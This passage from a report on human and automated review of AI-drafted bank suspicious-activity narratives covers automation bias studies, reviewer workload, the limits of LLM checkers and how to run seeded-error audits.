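
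These are volunteers' views of their own work, and nobody observed them making decisions. The LinkedIn sample may also differ from bank staff in general. The polls and interviews did not test how anyone reviews machine drafts, so any connection to drafting software is an inference. It is plausible because respondents said they looked for known patterns, and a draft that fits a typology may seem to have met the standard already. If reviewers also expect more trouble for missing a report than for filing a weak one, they have a reason to leave in an overstated accusation but not a wrong account number. Fear of the regulator therefore explains unnecessary reports better than careless ones.

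## Why reviewers approve wrong drafts: experiments in other fields

Researchers haven't yet counted how many errors bank investigators catch in drafted narratives, but they have run similar tests on doctors and paid online workers. These tests use seeded errors, which researchers place in the material deliberately. When people let such errors through, researchers usually blame automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and linked this bias to several causes, including trust in the machine, the difficulty of checking its output and the reviewer's expertise.

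### Doctors who sent wrong replies

The experiment most like SAR review is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine. It simulated a process used by several large American health systems, in which a language model drafts replies to patients' online messages and doctors can edit the drafts before sending them. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro's team gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions.

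On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts. Each wrong draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unedited, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Since 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each error, another four to eight apparently edited the reply but left the error in. Those replies would look properly reviewed in a log of edits.

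The study had only 20 doctors and four wrong drafts, so the catch rate is imprecise, and one unusually hard error could lower it considerably. The doctors may have been less careful with simulated messages than they would be with real patients, or more careful because they knew researchers would read their replies.

### Correcting takes more effort than accepting

A reviewer can approve a sentence by doing nothing, but to correct it they must find the right fact and rewrite the text. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), since published in Harvard Data Science Review, tested whether this extra effort makes people accept more errors. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks.

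Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant marked the value correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues had actually prepared the values by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

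Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while others only had to mark it. The first three values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. They measured performance on the same seven remaining tables for everyone, four with wrong values and three with correct ones.

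Participants who had to type corrections marked fewer values as incorrect and accepted more wrong ones. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy across seven tables was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). This difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak.

Accuracy in this experiment gives equal weight to accepting a wrong value and rejecting a correct one, but the two mistakes have very different consequences in a SAR. A reviewer who wrongly doubts the date of a wire transfer loses a couple of minutes confirming it, while one who accepts the invented claim that the restaurant owner refused to explain his cash leaves a false accusation in the report. So a bank could be worse off with reviewers who raise fewer false alarms but miss slightly more errors,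 even if their overall accuracy is the same.

Correcting a SAR also takes much more work than typing a number. To remove the invented refusal, the reviewer may have to find the branch note, call the teller, rewrite the paragraph and reopen the decision to file. This extra work would presumably discourage corrections more than the effort required in the experiment did, although Beck and colleagues tested only one level of effort.

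Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that doctors may spend more time editing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the reply. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system, using a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. If editing does take longer, a doctor who wants to save time has a reason not to look too hard for faults in the draft.

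Reviewers may miss some errors because they don't recognise them, even when they are willing to make the effort to correct them. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were on every screen. The first two kinds resemble a wrong digit in an account number and a transaction taken from the wrong month, while the third is more like calling deposits "structuring" when they don't fit the definition.

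The bonus had no meaningful effect on any of these results. Participants may already have been trying their best, or may have thought £0.75 was too little or too hard to win. The finding gives little reason to expect that paying bank staff for accuracy would help, but it doesn't rule that out, because the money and the consequences would be different from those in the experiment.

### The draft sets the frame

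Someone who starts with a draft may never consider the case afresh. Psychologists call the influence of an initial suggestion anchoring. Romeo and Conti also link automation bias to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember evidence that fits an existing belief. An investigator who has just read "consistent with structuring" may treat every $9,000 deposit as confirmation and the owner's insurance story as an excuse. One who read the branch note first might see a cautious businessman.

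*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, offers some evidence that drafts influence the people who review them. In one study using 100 hypothetical messages, six cancer specialists gave more consistent replies when GPT-4 drafted them first. That is useful if the draft is right, but about 7% of the unedited drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The greater consistency shows that the drafts influenced what the specialists wrote, but not that the specialists accepted those errors.

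Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment can't measure anchoring because it had no group that read the tables without a suggested value. They cite earlier research on people who label text to train software. When labellers correct a machine's suggestions, the mistakes they leave tend to follow a pattern, while mistakes made when labelling from scratch are more random.

This matters when a bank treats agreement between reviewers as evidence that a narrative is right. If two investigators independently read the restaurant owner's file and both suspect structuring, their agreement is some evidence of it, but if they read the same draft first, they may agree only because of the draft. A second reader who ran a new search of the bank's systems would have better records but could still be influenced by the draft's explanation of the case.

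### Errors are rare, so attention lapses

Better drafts can make reviewers less careful. Romeo and Conti describe this as a paradox in which people trust a more accurate machine more and then fail to examine its output critically. A visible failure, particularly the first, can sharply reduce that trust, but a reviewer whose software seldom makes obvious mistakes may not see one for months.

Suppose an investigator reviews 20 drafts a week and 2% of them contain a material error, so she receives one such draft every two and a half weeks on average. If she catches a third of them, like the doctors in the simulation, she finds an error about every seven or eight weeks. To her, about one draft in 150 appears to be wrong, when the real figure is one in 50. Each error she misses makes the software look more reliable and her next check seem less necessary.

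Neither experiment tested people under these conditions. Four of the seven emissions tables had a wrong suggested value, and four of the 18 patient messages had wrong drafts. If people pay less attention as errors become rarer, bank reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in these experiments did, unless other differences make up for it.

Beck and colleagues tested whether early experience with the AI changes later behaviour. Participants who first saw three wrong values were no better at finding later errors than those who first saw three correct ones. They may have judged each table separately, or arrived with opinions that three examples could not change. This is some evidence against a quick loss of vigilance, but an investigator might read hundreds of drafts, far more than the three examples tested here.

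Participants also spent about the same time on tables with wrong values (54 seconds) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds). A bank that tracked only review time would have no indication of which drafts contained errors.

### An omission leaves nothing to notice

In research on automation bias, an error of commission means acting on a wrong suggestion from the machine, and an error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer of the restaurant draft could make both, the first by leaving in the invented refusal and the second by never looking for the missing wires.

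Medical notes provide the best evidence on how often drafts leave things out. Ambient software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used this software for two months in 2024 and rated 356 drafts. They reported omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if the doctor had not corrected it.

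The doctors had been present at the consultations and usually rated the notes the same day, so they could compare each draft with their own memory. If a doctor had also forgotten what a draft left out, the omission wasn't counted, so the 18% figure may be too low. A bank investigator is usually less able to notice an omission, having never met the restaurant owner or heard what he told the teller.

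In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI-assisted medical and dental records and concluded that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. They report invented material in 1.47% of the sentences in notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. Reviewers judged 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Most omissions are harmless because a good note leaves out much of what people say. A SAR narrative should also be selective, so its reviewer has to distinguish harmless omissions, such as a grocery payment, from serious ones, such as a $48,000 wire.

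A bank should also compare drafts with what people write unaided. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out but more likely to invent it or add unnecessary detail. If the same were true of SARs, a bank's narratives could be more complete on average, but a reviewer who assumed a draft was complete could still approve one that left out the wires.

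### Workload shortens the check

Romeo and Conti draw on earlier reviews that found that time pressure and heavy workloads increase automation bias. One treated mental overload as the main reason people don't verify a machine's output properly. People are also more likely to trust an output unduly when it is hard to check. A reviewer with a long queue might still click a link to confirm a deposit, but accept a claim about the customer's usual business that would take half an hour to test.

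The evidence from individual experiments is weaker. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors and were more accurate after the analysis accounted for other factors, but they also raised more false alarms. The unadjusted correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Beck and colleagues didn't assign people to work quickly or slowly, so careful people may have taken longer anyway.

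A study of dictated hospital notes gives another example of hurried review. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the note. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

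A doctor needs no special knowledge to notice a row of question marks, so some of these notes probably got a very quick look or none at all. Zhou and colleagues question whether doctors have enough time to review their notes even superficially. They recorded how long each note waited for a signature, a median of about 23 hours, but not how long the doctor spent reading it. The question marks are strong evidence of poor checking, but only indirect evidence that workload caused it.

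### Favourable attitudes to AI lower suspicion

People's attitudes to AI predicted performance in the emissions experiment better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. More sceptical participants accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values.

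This result held after Beck and colleagues accounted for demographic differences and time spent. But they could not assign attitudes at random, so something else may explain it. For instance, sceptics might be more careful in general. The participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI.

Sceptics also had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the seven values were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors but rejects 20% of correct values, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 10%. On the seven tables, the sceptic would be right 80% of the time and the enthusiast 76%. If only 2% of values were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 80% of the time, but the enthusiast almost 90%. At that error rate, a bank that judged reviewers by accuracy alone would prefer the enthusiast, even though the enthusiast misses nearly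 twice as many errors.

The patient-message simulation fits this explanation but can't test it, because nearly all the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy, leaving too few sceptics for a useful comparison. Doctors do differ greatly, however, in how much they edit drafts from the same software. Among those using ambient software at Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, though specialty and writing style probably account for some of this.

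### When human review works

People sometimes remove most of the errors in a machine's draft, as they did with the dictated notes between the first version and the signed one. Zhou and colleagues checked every version against their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, directly or indirectly.

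| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but two people reviewed each note. Transcriptionists removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and doctors then removed about half of the rest. These figures are net of any new errors the reviewers introduced.

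The transcriptionists corrected text for a living and had the original recording. The doctors had other work to do and received notes that somebody had already corrected, much like a bank supervisor who approves a narrative after an investigator has edited it. But the doctors had dictated the notes themselves, whereas the supervisor may be seeing the case for the first time.

Speech recognition also makes many obvious errors. In the study, "driving a Camry" became "driving an Academy", and "serial" became "cereal". If a language model invents a conversation with a customer, the sentence is more likely to make sense. But some of the speech-recognition errors were just as plausible, such as writing that a patient "did agree" with a recommendation when the doctor had said "disagreed".

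Omissions did not seem unusually hard for the signing doctors to correct, since they fixed about 24% of the errors in which words were missing and 18% of those in which words had been added. But a missing word often makes a sentence sound wrong, while the restaurant narrative reads well without any mention of the two wire transfers.

Doctors also accept drafts less readily in their daily work than the simulation might suggest. Hu and colleagues include three studies of live use, in which clinicians used 12%, about 20%, and between 17.5% and 35.8% of the drafts they received. In the last study, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Clinicians who use so few drafts are not approving them almost regardless of whether they are right.

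Doctors may ignore a drafted reply because of its tone or length, so low use of the drafts doesn't prove that doctors catch errors. They can also reject a draft with little effort by typing a short reply. An investigator who rejects a SAR draft may have to write a whole narrative, so the same dissatisfaction with the text could lead investigators to edit more and reject less.

### More editing can make things worse

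In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment that shows why a bank shouldn't assume that more edits mean better narratives. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, using only short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova matched the sources so that their estimates were almost identical.

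Some students had to accept the estimate they received, while others could adjust it. The adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust the worse estimates, they tended to change them by less. They also changed estimates less often when they thought the model had produced them. The evidence that adjustments harmed the model's estimates in particular was weaker, because that difference wasn't statistically significant.

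The students had no test papers to consult, so they had little way of knowing which estimates were badly wrong. A reviewer who changes "unusually large for a business of this type" to "somewhat large" on a hunch is in much the same position. But a reviewer who adds up the deposit records and replaces $162,400 with $126,400 can confirm the correction from those records. Editing should help when the reviewer has information that the software lacked or misread, but it may do harm when the reviewer is guessing.

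### What carries over to SAR review

Bank reviewers probably miss errors for the same reasons as the participants in these experiments, but the catch rates are a poor guide to how many errors bank staff would catch. Sele and Chugunova note that the value of human oversight probably depends on how reliable the software is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the output. Time and feedback also matter.

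| Condition | In the experiments | In SAR review |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Online workers and students had little; doctors had a lot | Investigators know typologies, but not every customer's trade |
| Source record | A small table, a recording, or only a short profile | A large case file that may be missing records |
| Time | Online workers could take longer at little cost | Filing deadlines and a queue of other cases |
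| Feedback | Researchers knew the right answers | The bank rarely learns that a narrative was wrong |

Expertise should help most with errors of judgement. A trained investigator would probably do better on the definition of structuring than the online workers did on the rules about emissions, but knowing the law on structuring doesn't help an investigator notice a wrong account number. Romeo and Conti also found that experienced people can still rely too much on automation, and the doctors who missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts were experts.

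A bank's reviewers could do better or worse than the people in these studies, depending on their access to records. The online workers had one value to check and the right answer in front of them, which may be why they did much better on simple errors than the doctors did on patient messages. An investigator has many statements to check against a much larger file. Linking each statement to its source could make checking what is written almost as easy as in the emissions task, but it wouldn't help reviewers find omissions.

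Time pressure is likely to be greater in a bank than in the emissions task, where slow participants only earned less per hour. The 30-day filing deadline leaves enough time to review one case carefully, but investigators are under pressure from the other cases in their queue, especially if the bank bought the software expecting each investigator to handle more cases.

Feedback may be the biggest difference between reviewing these narratives and ordinary medical work. A doctor who sends a wrong reply may hear from a confused patient or notice the mistake at the next appointment. The restaurant owner can't complain about a bank's report because he isn't allowed to know it exists. An investigator at the authority who finds a narrative misleading may move on without telling the bank. The bank's reviewer therefore has few chances to discover that a draft she trusted was wrong, and little reason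 to read the next one more carefully.

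## Changes to the review that help it catch errors

A bonus for accuracy made no difference in the emissions experiment, so telling investigators to take more care may not help much. A bank can instead change what investigators see first, how much effort a correction takes, and who reads the case file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, which gives some reason to think such changes could help. No published study appears to have tested these changes on people who review SAR drafts, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

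| Change | Errors it should help catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator records a decision and reasons before seeing the draft | Wrong typology, overstated suspicion | Reading the file first |
| The software links each claim to its record | Wrong amounts, invented events | Building and testing the links |
| The investigator searches separately for missing transactions and innocent explanations | Omissions | Reading records that the software was meant to read |
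| One click flags a doubtful sentence | Errors that an investigator suspects but would leave alone | More false alarms |
| Complex cases get a fuller review | Errors in cases with several suspects or typologies | Less attention to cases that only look simple |
| A second person judges from the file, without the draft | Wrong decisions to file | A second investigation |

### Deciding before reading the draft

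Under this change, the investigator opens the case file without the draft and writes down whether the bank should file, which typology fits, and the best innocent explanation. The software shows her the draft only after she has done this, and she must explain in writing how she settled any disagreement between it and her notes. In the restaurant case, she might note that the owner's insurance explains his cash deposits but that nothing explains the two $48,000 wires. If the draft described the deposits as structuring and left out the wires, it would contradict her notes on both points.

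Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people reason about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. It also describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

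The evidence on forcing functions is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. That study is relevant to banks because judging whether a customer is laundering money also involves incomplete evidence and no record that contains the answer.

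People often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A short delay is a less burdensome option. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI exceeded 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation, which reduced inappropriate reliance and made their decisions more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an extra click for the same purpose. A reviewer may be able to reconsider a recommendation in ten seconds, but would need longer to find a branch note.

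Investigators take much longer when they record a decision before reading the draft, and the method works only if the case file doesn't open with a machine summary that already contains the word "structuring". But it gives the bank a useful record of how often investigators change their minds after reading a draft, and in which direction.

### Checking what the draft says and what it leaves out

Links help if they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In the earlier invented case of a draft with 25 claims, links cut a full check from 50 minutes to about 6.

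A link should lead to the bank's own record. *SCAFDS* ties each claim to a number from the classifier, which a reviewer can't compare with anything in the customer's account. Abolfadl (2026) prefers statements such as "removing these two payments moves the score below threshold" in *KONTOGRAPH*, which describes an anti-money-laundering system he tested on simulated payments. An investigator can look up the two payments, but the statement only explains why the software raised an alert and doesn't show whether the customer did anything wrong.

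To find omissions, which links don't reveal, the investigator could sort the account's transactions by size and mark each large or unusual one as included in the draft, irrelevant, or missing. In the restaurant owner's case, the two wires would appear at the top of the list. The investigator would then look for innocent explanations in branch notes, earlier reports and the account's activity in the same months of the previous year.

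Software could support this search by giving reasons not to file. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants made better decisions when the system chose between supporting explanations and counter-explanations based on how much they trusted it. In a bank, a counter-explanation might be that the florist made similar deposits last February. But the software can offer this only if it has retrieved last year's deposits, so it can't replace the investigator's own search.

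### Making a flag as easy as an approval

People in the emissions experiment rejected fewer values when they had to type the correct one. A bank could reduce this effort by letting an investigator flag a doubtful sentence with one click and keep reading. The software would then block the filing until someone resolved the flag. It could also require a click to confirm each important claim, so that approving a claim took as much effort as doubting it.

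More flags will also mean more false alarms. Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. An investigator flags 14 of the wrong claims and 5% of the other 980, making 63 flags. Resolving them at two minutes each takes about two hours, or roughly four minutes for each narrative of 30 claims. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend on 14 corrections, but more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, and a manager who judged investigators by that share would soon discourage them from flagging.

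### Which cases need a fuller review

Naik and colleagues found that single-prompt drafts were least reliable in complex cases. A bank can identify these cases before the software writes anything, for example by the number of suspects, and assign them more time or a more experienced investigator. But it shouldn't rely on complexity alone. The restaurant case has one suspect and one apparent typology, so it would probably get a quick review, with its two wires still missing. The bank could learn how often this happens by giving a random sample of simple cases the full review.

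In the fullest review, a second person reads the case file without seeing the draft or the first investigator's conclusion, and decides whether to file. If the two disagree, a third person looks at both sets of reasons. If they agree, their agreement doesn't come from reading the same draft, but both may have missed a record that isn't in the file.

Reading the file takes a lot of time for any one case, but not necessarily across all of them. If it takes an hour and a bank does it for one case in ten, the average is six minutes a case. FinCEN estimates 8 to 11 minutes of a supervisor's time for a standard report, so a bank could consider giving fewer narratives a second reading and doing those readings properly.

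### What ordinary code can check

A short program can do some checks without a person or a language model. It can pull every amount, date, account number and name out of a draft, look each one up in the bank's records, and list those that don't match. It can also add up the restaurant owner's 14 deposits and show that they total $126,400, not $162,400. It checks the last draft of the day as well as the first, which a tired reviewer may not.

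Such a program can't check whether the owner refused to explain his cash, because no field in the records holds that fact. It also can't check whether "structuring" is the right word. To help catch omissions, a program can list every transaction above some size that the draft doesn't mention. The list would include the wires, but it might also include the restaurant's rent and wages, and a person would have to decide which mattered.

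Code that checks drafts can also be wrong, and people may not notice by reading it. Abolfadl found three defects in *KONTOGRAPH* that had passed code review. One gave every account a history of one earlier payment at its first payment. Another confused an account's outgoing history with its incoming history. He found them with automated tests that calculated each value in two ways and replaced later payments with invented ones to see whether any earlier value changed. If a bank's software had a similar defect, a draft could describe payments that never happened, and a checker that used the same values would approve it.

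### When a language model checks the draft

Language models can compare documents without neat fields, and do this best when the question is narrow. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for about 80,000 Portuguese claims for home energy improvements, each with around 11 supporting documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o read details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total from the documents. Software compared these details with the claim form and sent mismatches to a person.

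In a test on 200 applications, Marques and colleagues counted 76% of these checks as needing no human because the result was either right or obviously wrong, such as a misplaced digit. The 76% is therefore not an accuracy rate. In use, the system raised reviewers' productivity by about 20%. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which suggests that the extra speed did not make decisions worse, although other things may have changed at the same time.

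The study is the best support here for sending difficult items to people and leaving the rest to software. But its checks resemble those on the names, dates and amounts in a SAR. The model did not have to judge whether an applicant's story made sense or identify what the applicant had left out.

Models did much worse when they had to find errors for themselves. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 research manuscripts for *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an audit published in August 2026. He made sure each manuscript still contained evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could find them. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts under two prompts. One asked for an ordinary review, and the other also told the model to check numbers and claims against the results, tables and figures.

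The models reviewed each altered manuscript 36 times under each prompt, with and without figures and with different author affiliations. Repeated attempts to find the same error are not independent, so Alharbi treated each of the 145 errors as a cluster when calculating statistical significance. An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

The models found 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the checking prompt. Detection under the ordinary prompt varied greatly by model and type of error:

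| Inserted error | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A reader can sometimes spot an invalid statistical claim from one sentence, for instance if it calls a result significant and gives a p-value of 0.08. To find a reversed trend, the reader has to compare the sentence with evidence elsewhere, and a bank's reviewer has to do the same to find that a customer received money the draft says he sent. Half of the reviews that models wrote without being given figures also described figures the models had never seen. Newer models would probably do better, but a bank would have to test that on its own drafts.

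Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, tested a task closer to checking a draft against a file. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, ten documents and a table of information that a person had extracted from them. When the table contained deliberate errors, the model found 2 of 39. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also failed to notice when the researchers swapped columns, or swapped whole rows so that one document's findings were assigned to another.

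In a suspicious-activity report (SAR), a swapped row could put one suspect's payments under another's name. The model tested by Stewart-Evans and colleagues cited page numbers for the wrong entries, which would have falsely reassured a reviewer who didn't open the references. Where possible, a bank should have ordinary code create links from the records themselves. The study used one model and gave it several documents at once, which may have made the task harder.

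Omissions are particularly difficult for models to catch. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of medical notes that differed by one error and had models score both notes against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing. Guessing would have given 50%. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether models notice deleted text, found that the task got harder when there were fewer deletions. A SAR draft that omits a single wire transfer may therefore be harder for a model to check than a very incomplete one.

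Breaking the question into steps helped the model find omissions. Asking "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Fox and colleagues instead had it list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another wrongly flagged 6.2% and caught 36.9%, which still left more than six in ten undetected.

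People may not share models' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro's team in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. A bank could therefore have a model produce the list of facts and a person decide what the draft should have included.

### Why a checker can repeat the drafter's mistake

A second model that reads only the software's search results can't find a branch note that the search missed, and neither can a second human reader. Co-Investigator AI's validation agent also compares drafts with earlier approved narratives, so if investigators have approved drafts that called innocent deposits structuring, a new draft with the same error will look consistent with them. To avoid these problems, the checker needs to start from the original records and run its own search.

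Different models can also make the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each of several hundred prompts. The models come from three companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

If two models are each wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64% of questions. If they are both wrong 7.7 times as often as that, the figure rises to about 5%. The second model would then catch only about three of the first model's eight errors per hundred questions, whereas a checker with independent errors would catch more than seven.

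Hossain and colleagues use the formula *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] to calculate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to, where *n* is the number of automated judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models *ρ* was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Another group had ten judges, made up of five weaker models with two different prompts each. Its *ρ* was 0.21, so it was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

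A checking model bought from another company may still miss the same errors as the drafting model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between companies as within one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places. None of these tests involved SARs, but they suggest that a bank should treat two models' approval of a narrative as somewhat stronger evidence than one approval and much weaker evidence than two independent approvals.

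### What edit rates and approval rates mean

Banks can easily count how many sentences investigators change, how many drafts they approve and how long their reviews take, but each of these numbers has at least two possible explanations.

| Measure | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few edits | The drafts are accurate | Nobody checks them |
| Many edits | Investigators check carefully | The drafts are poor, or investigators are only polishing the style |
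| High approval rate | The classifier passes on good cases | Approval is a rubber stamp |
| Short reviews | Links make checking quick | Investigators skim |

Suppose two banks each produce drafts containing 1,000 statements, and investigators at each bank correct 50 of them. The first bank's drafts contained only those 50 errors, while the second's contained 150 in total. Both banks have an edit rate of 5%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 33%.

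The Portuguese study contains a real example of this ambiguity. In a separate programme of grants to companies, GPT-4o summarised long applications. Reviewers' summaries had an average similarity to the model's of 0.77 when they worked without the tool and 0.99 when they had it, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool helps reviewers to standardise their work, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores similarity between AI text and a person's final text as a possible sign of overreliance. The 0.99 figure fits either view, because similarity doesn't measure whether the model's summaries were right.

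### How to run a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test resolves the ambiguity because the bank knows which errors were in the drafts. A bank could run one as follows:

1. Staff who will not be reviewing choose a set of drafts and check them thoroughly against the bank's records, so that they start from clean text.
2. They choose realistic errors of several types, ideally ones that the bank has found in its own drafts, and decide in advance which are material.
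3. They insert one error into each selected draft and record it in an answer key. They also confirm that a reviewer could find it from the records available. Removing a fact takes particular care, because it may still appear elsewhere in the text. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.
4. They mix these drafts with many unaltered ones. Investigators know that the bank runs such tests, but not when or on which drafts.
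5. Investigators review the drafts with their usual screens, records and workload.
6. Somebody compares the results with the answer key. An error counts as caught only if the investigator corrected or flagged that error, and not merely if she edited the draft. The bank also counts false alarms in the clean drafts.
7. Staff remove every seeded error before any report is filed, including those the investigators missed.

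Banks should have software block drafts with seeded errors from the filing system as soon as staff create them, rather than rely on a reminder to remove the errors. After the review, staff return to the clean text, add any of the investigator's changes that improve it, and have another person check the result against the list of seeded errors. If a seeded error could have influenced the decision to file, somebody must make that decision again from the clean version, within the filing deadline. Using copies of closed cases avoids most of this risk, though investigators may recognise them.

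The test also gives investigators feedback they almost never get from the authorities. An investigator who learns that she approved an invented refusal has a specific reason to check the next refusal that a draft reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank plants 40 errors in draft narratives and its investigators catch 22, a catch rate of 55%. A simple 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of errors. This gives 55% plus or minus about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 70%.

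The bank then splits the result by type. The intervals in this table use the Wilson method, which works better for small numbers.

| Seeded error | Seeded | Caught | Catch rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, date or party | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| Invented event | 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Wrong typology or overstated claim | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
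| Omission | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |

The intervals for wrong details and omissions are wide but don't overlap, so investigators at this bank are almost certainly worse at finding omissions than wrong details. The bank should fund the separate search through the records before it spends more on links.

The overall catch rate of 55% depends on the bank's choice to seed ten errors of each type. If half of the errors in its real drafts were omissions and the other types shared the rest equally, the same investigators would catch about 43%. A bank could raise its measured rate by seeding only wrong digits.

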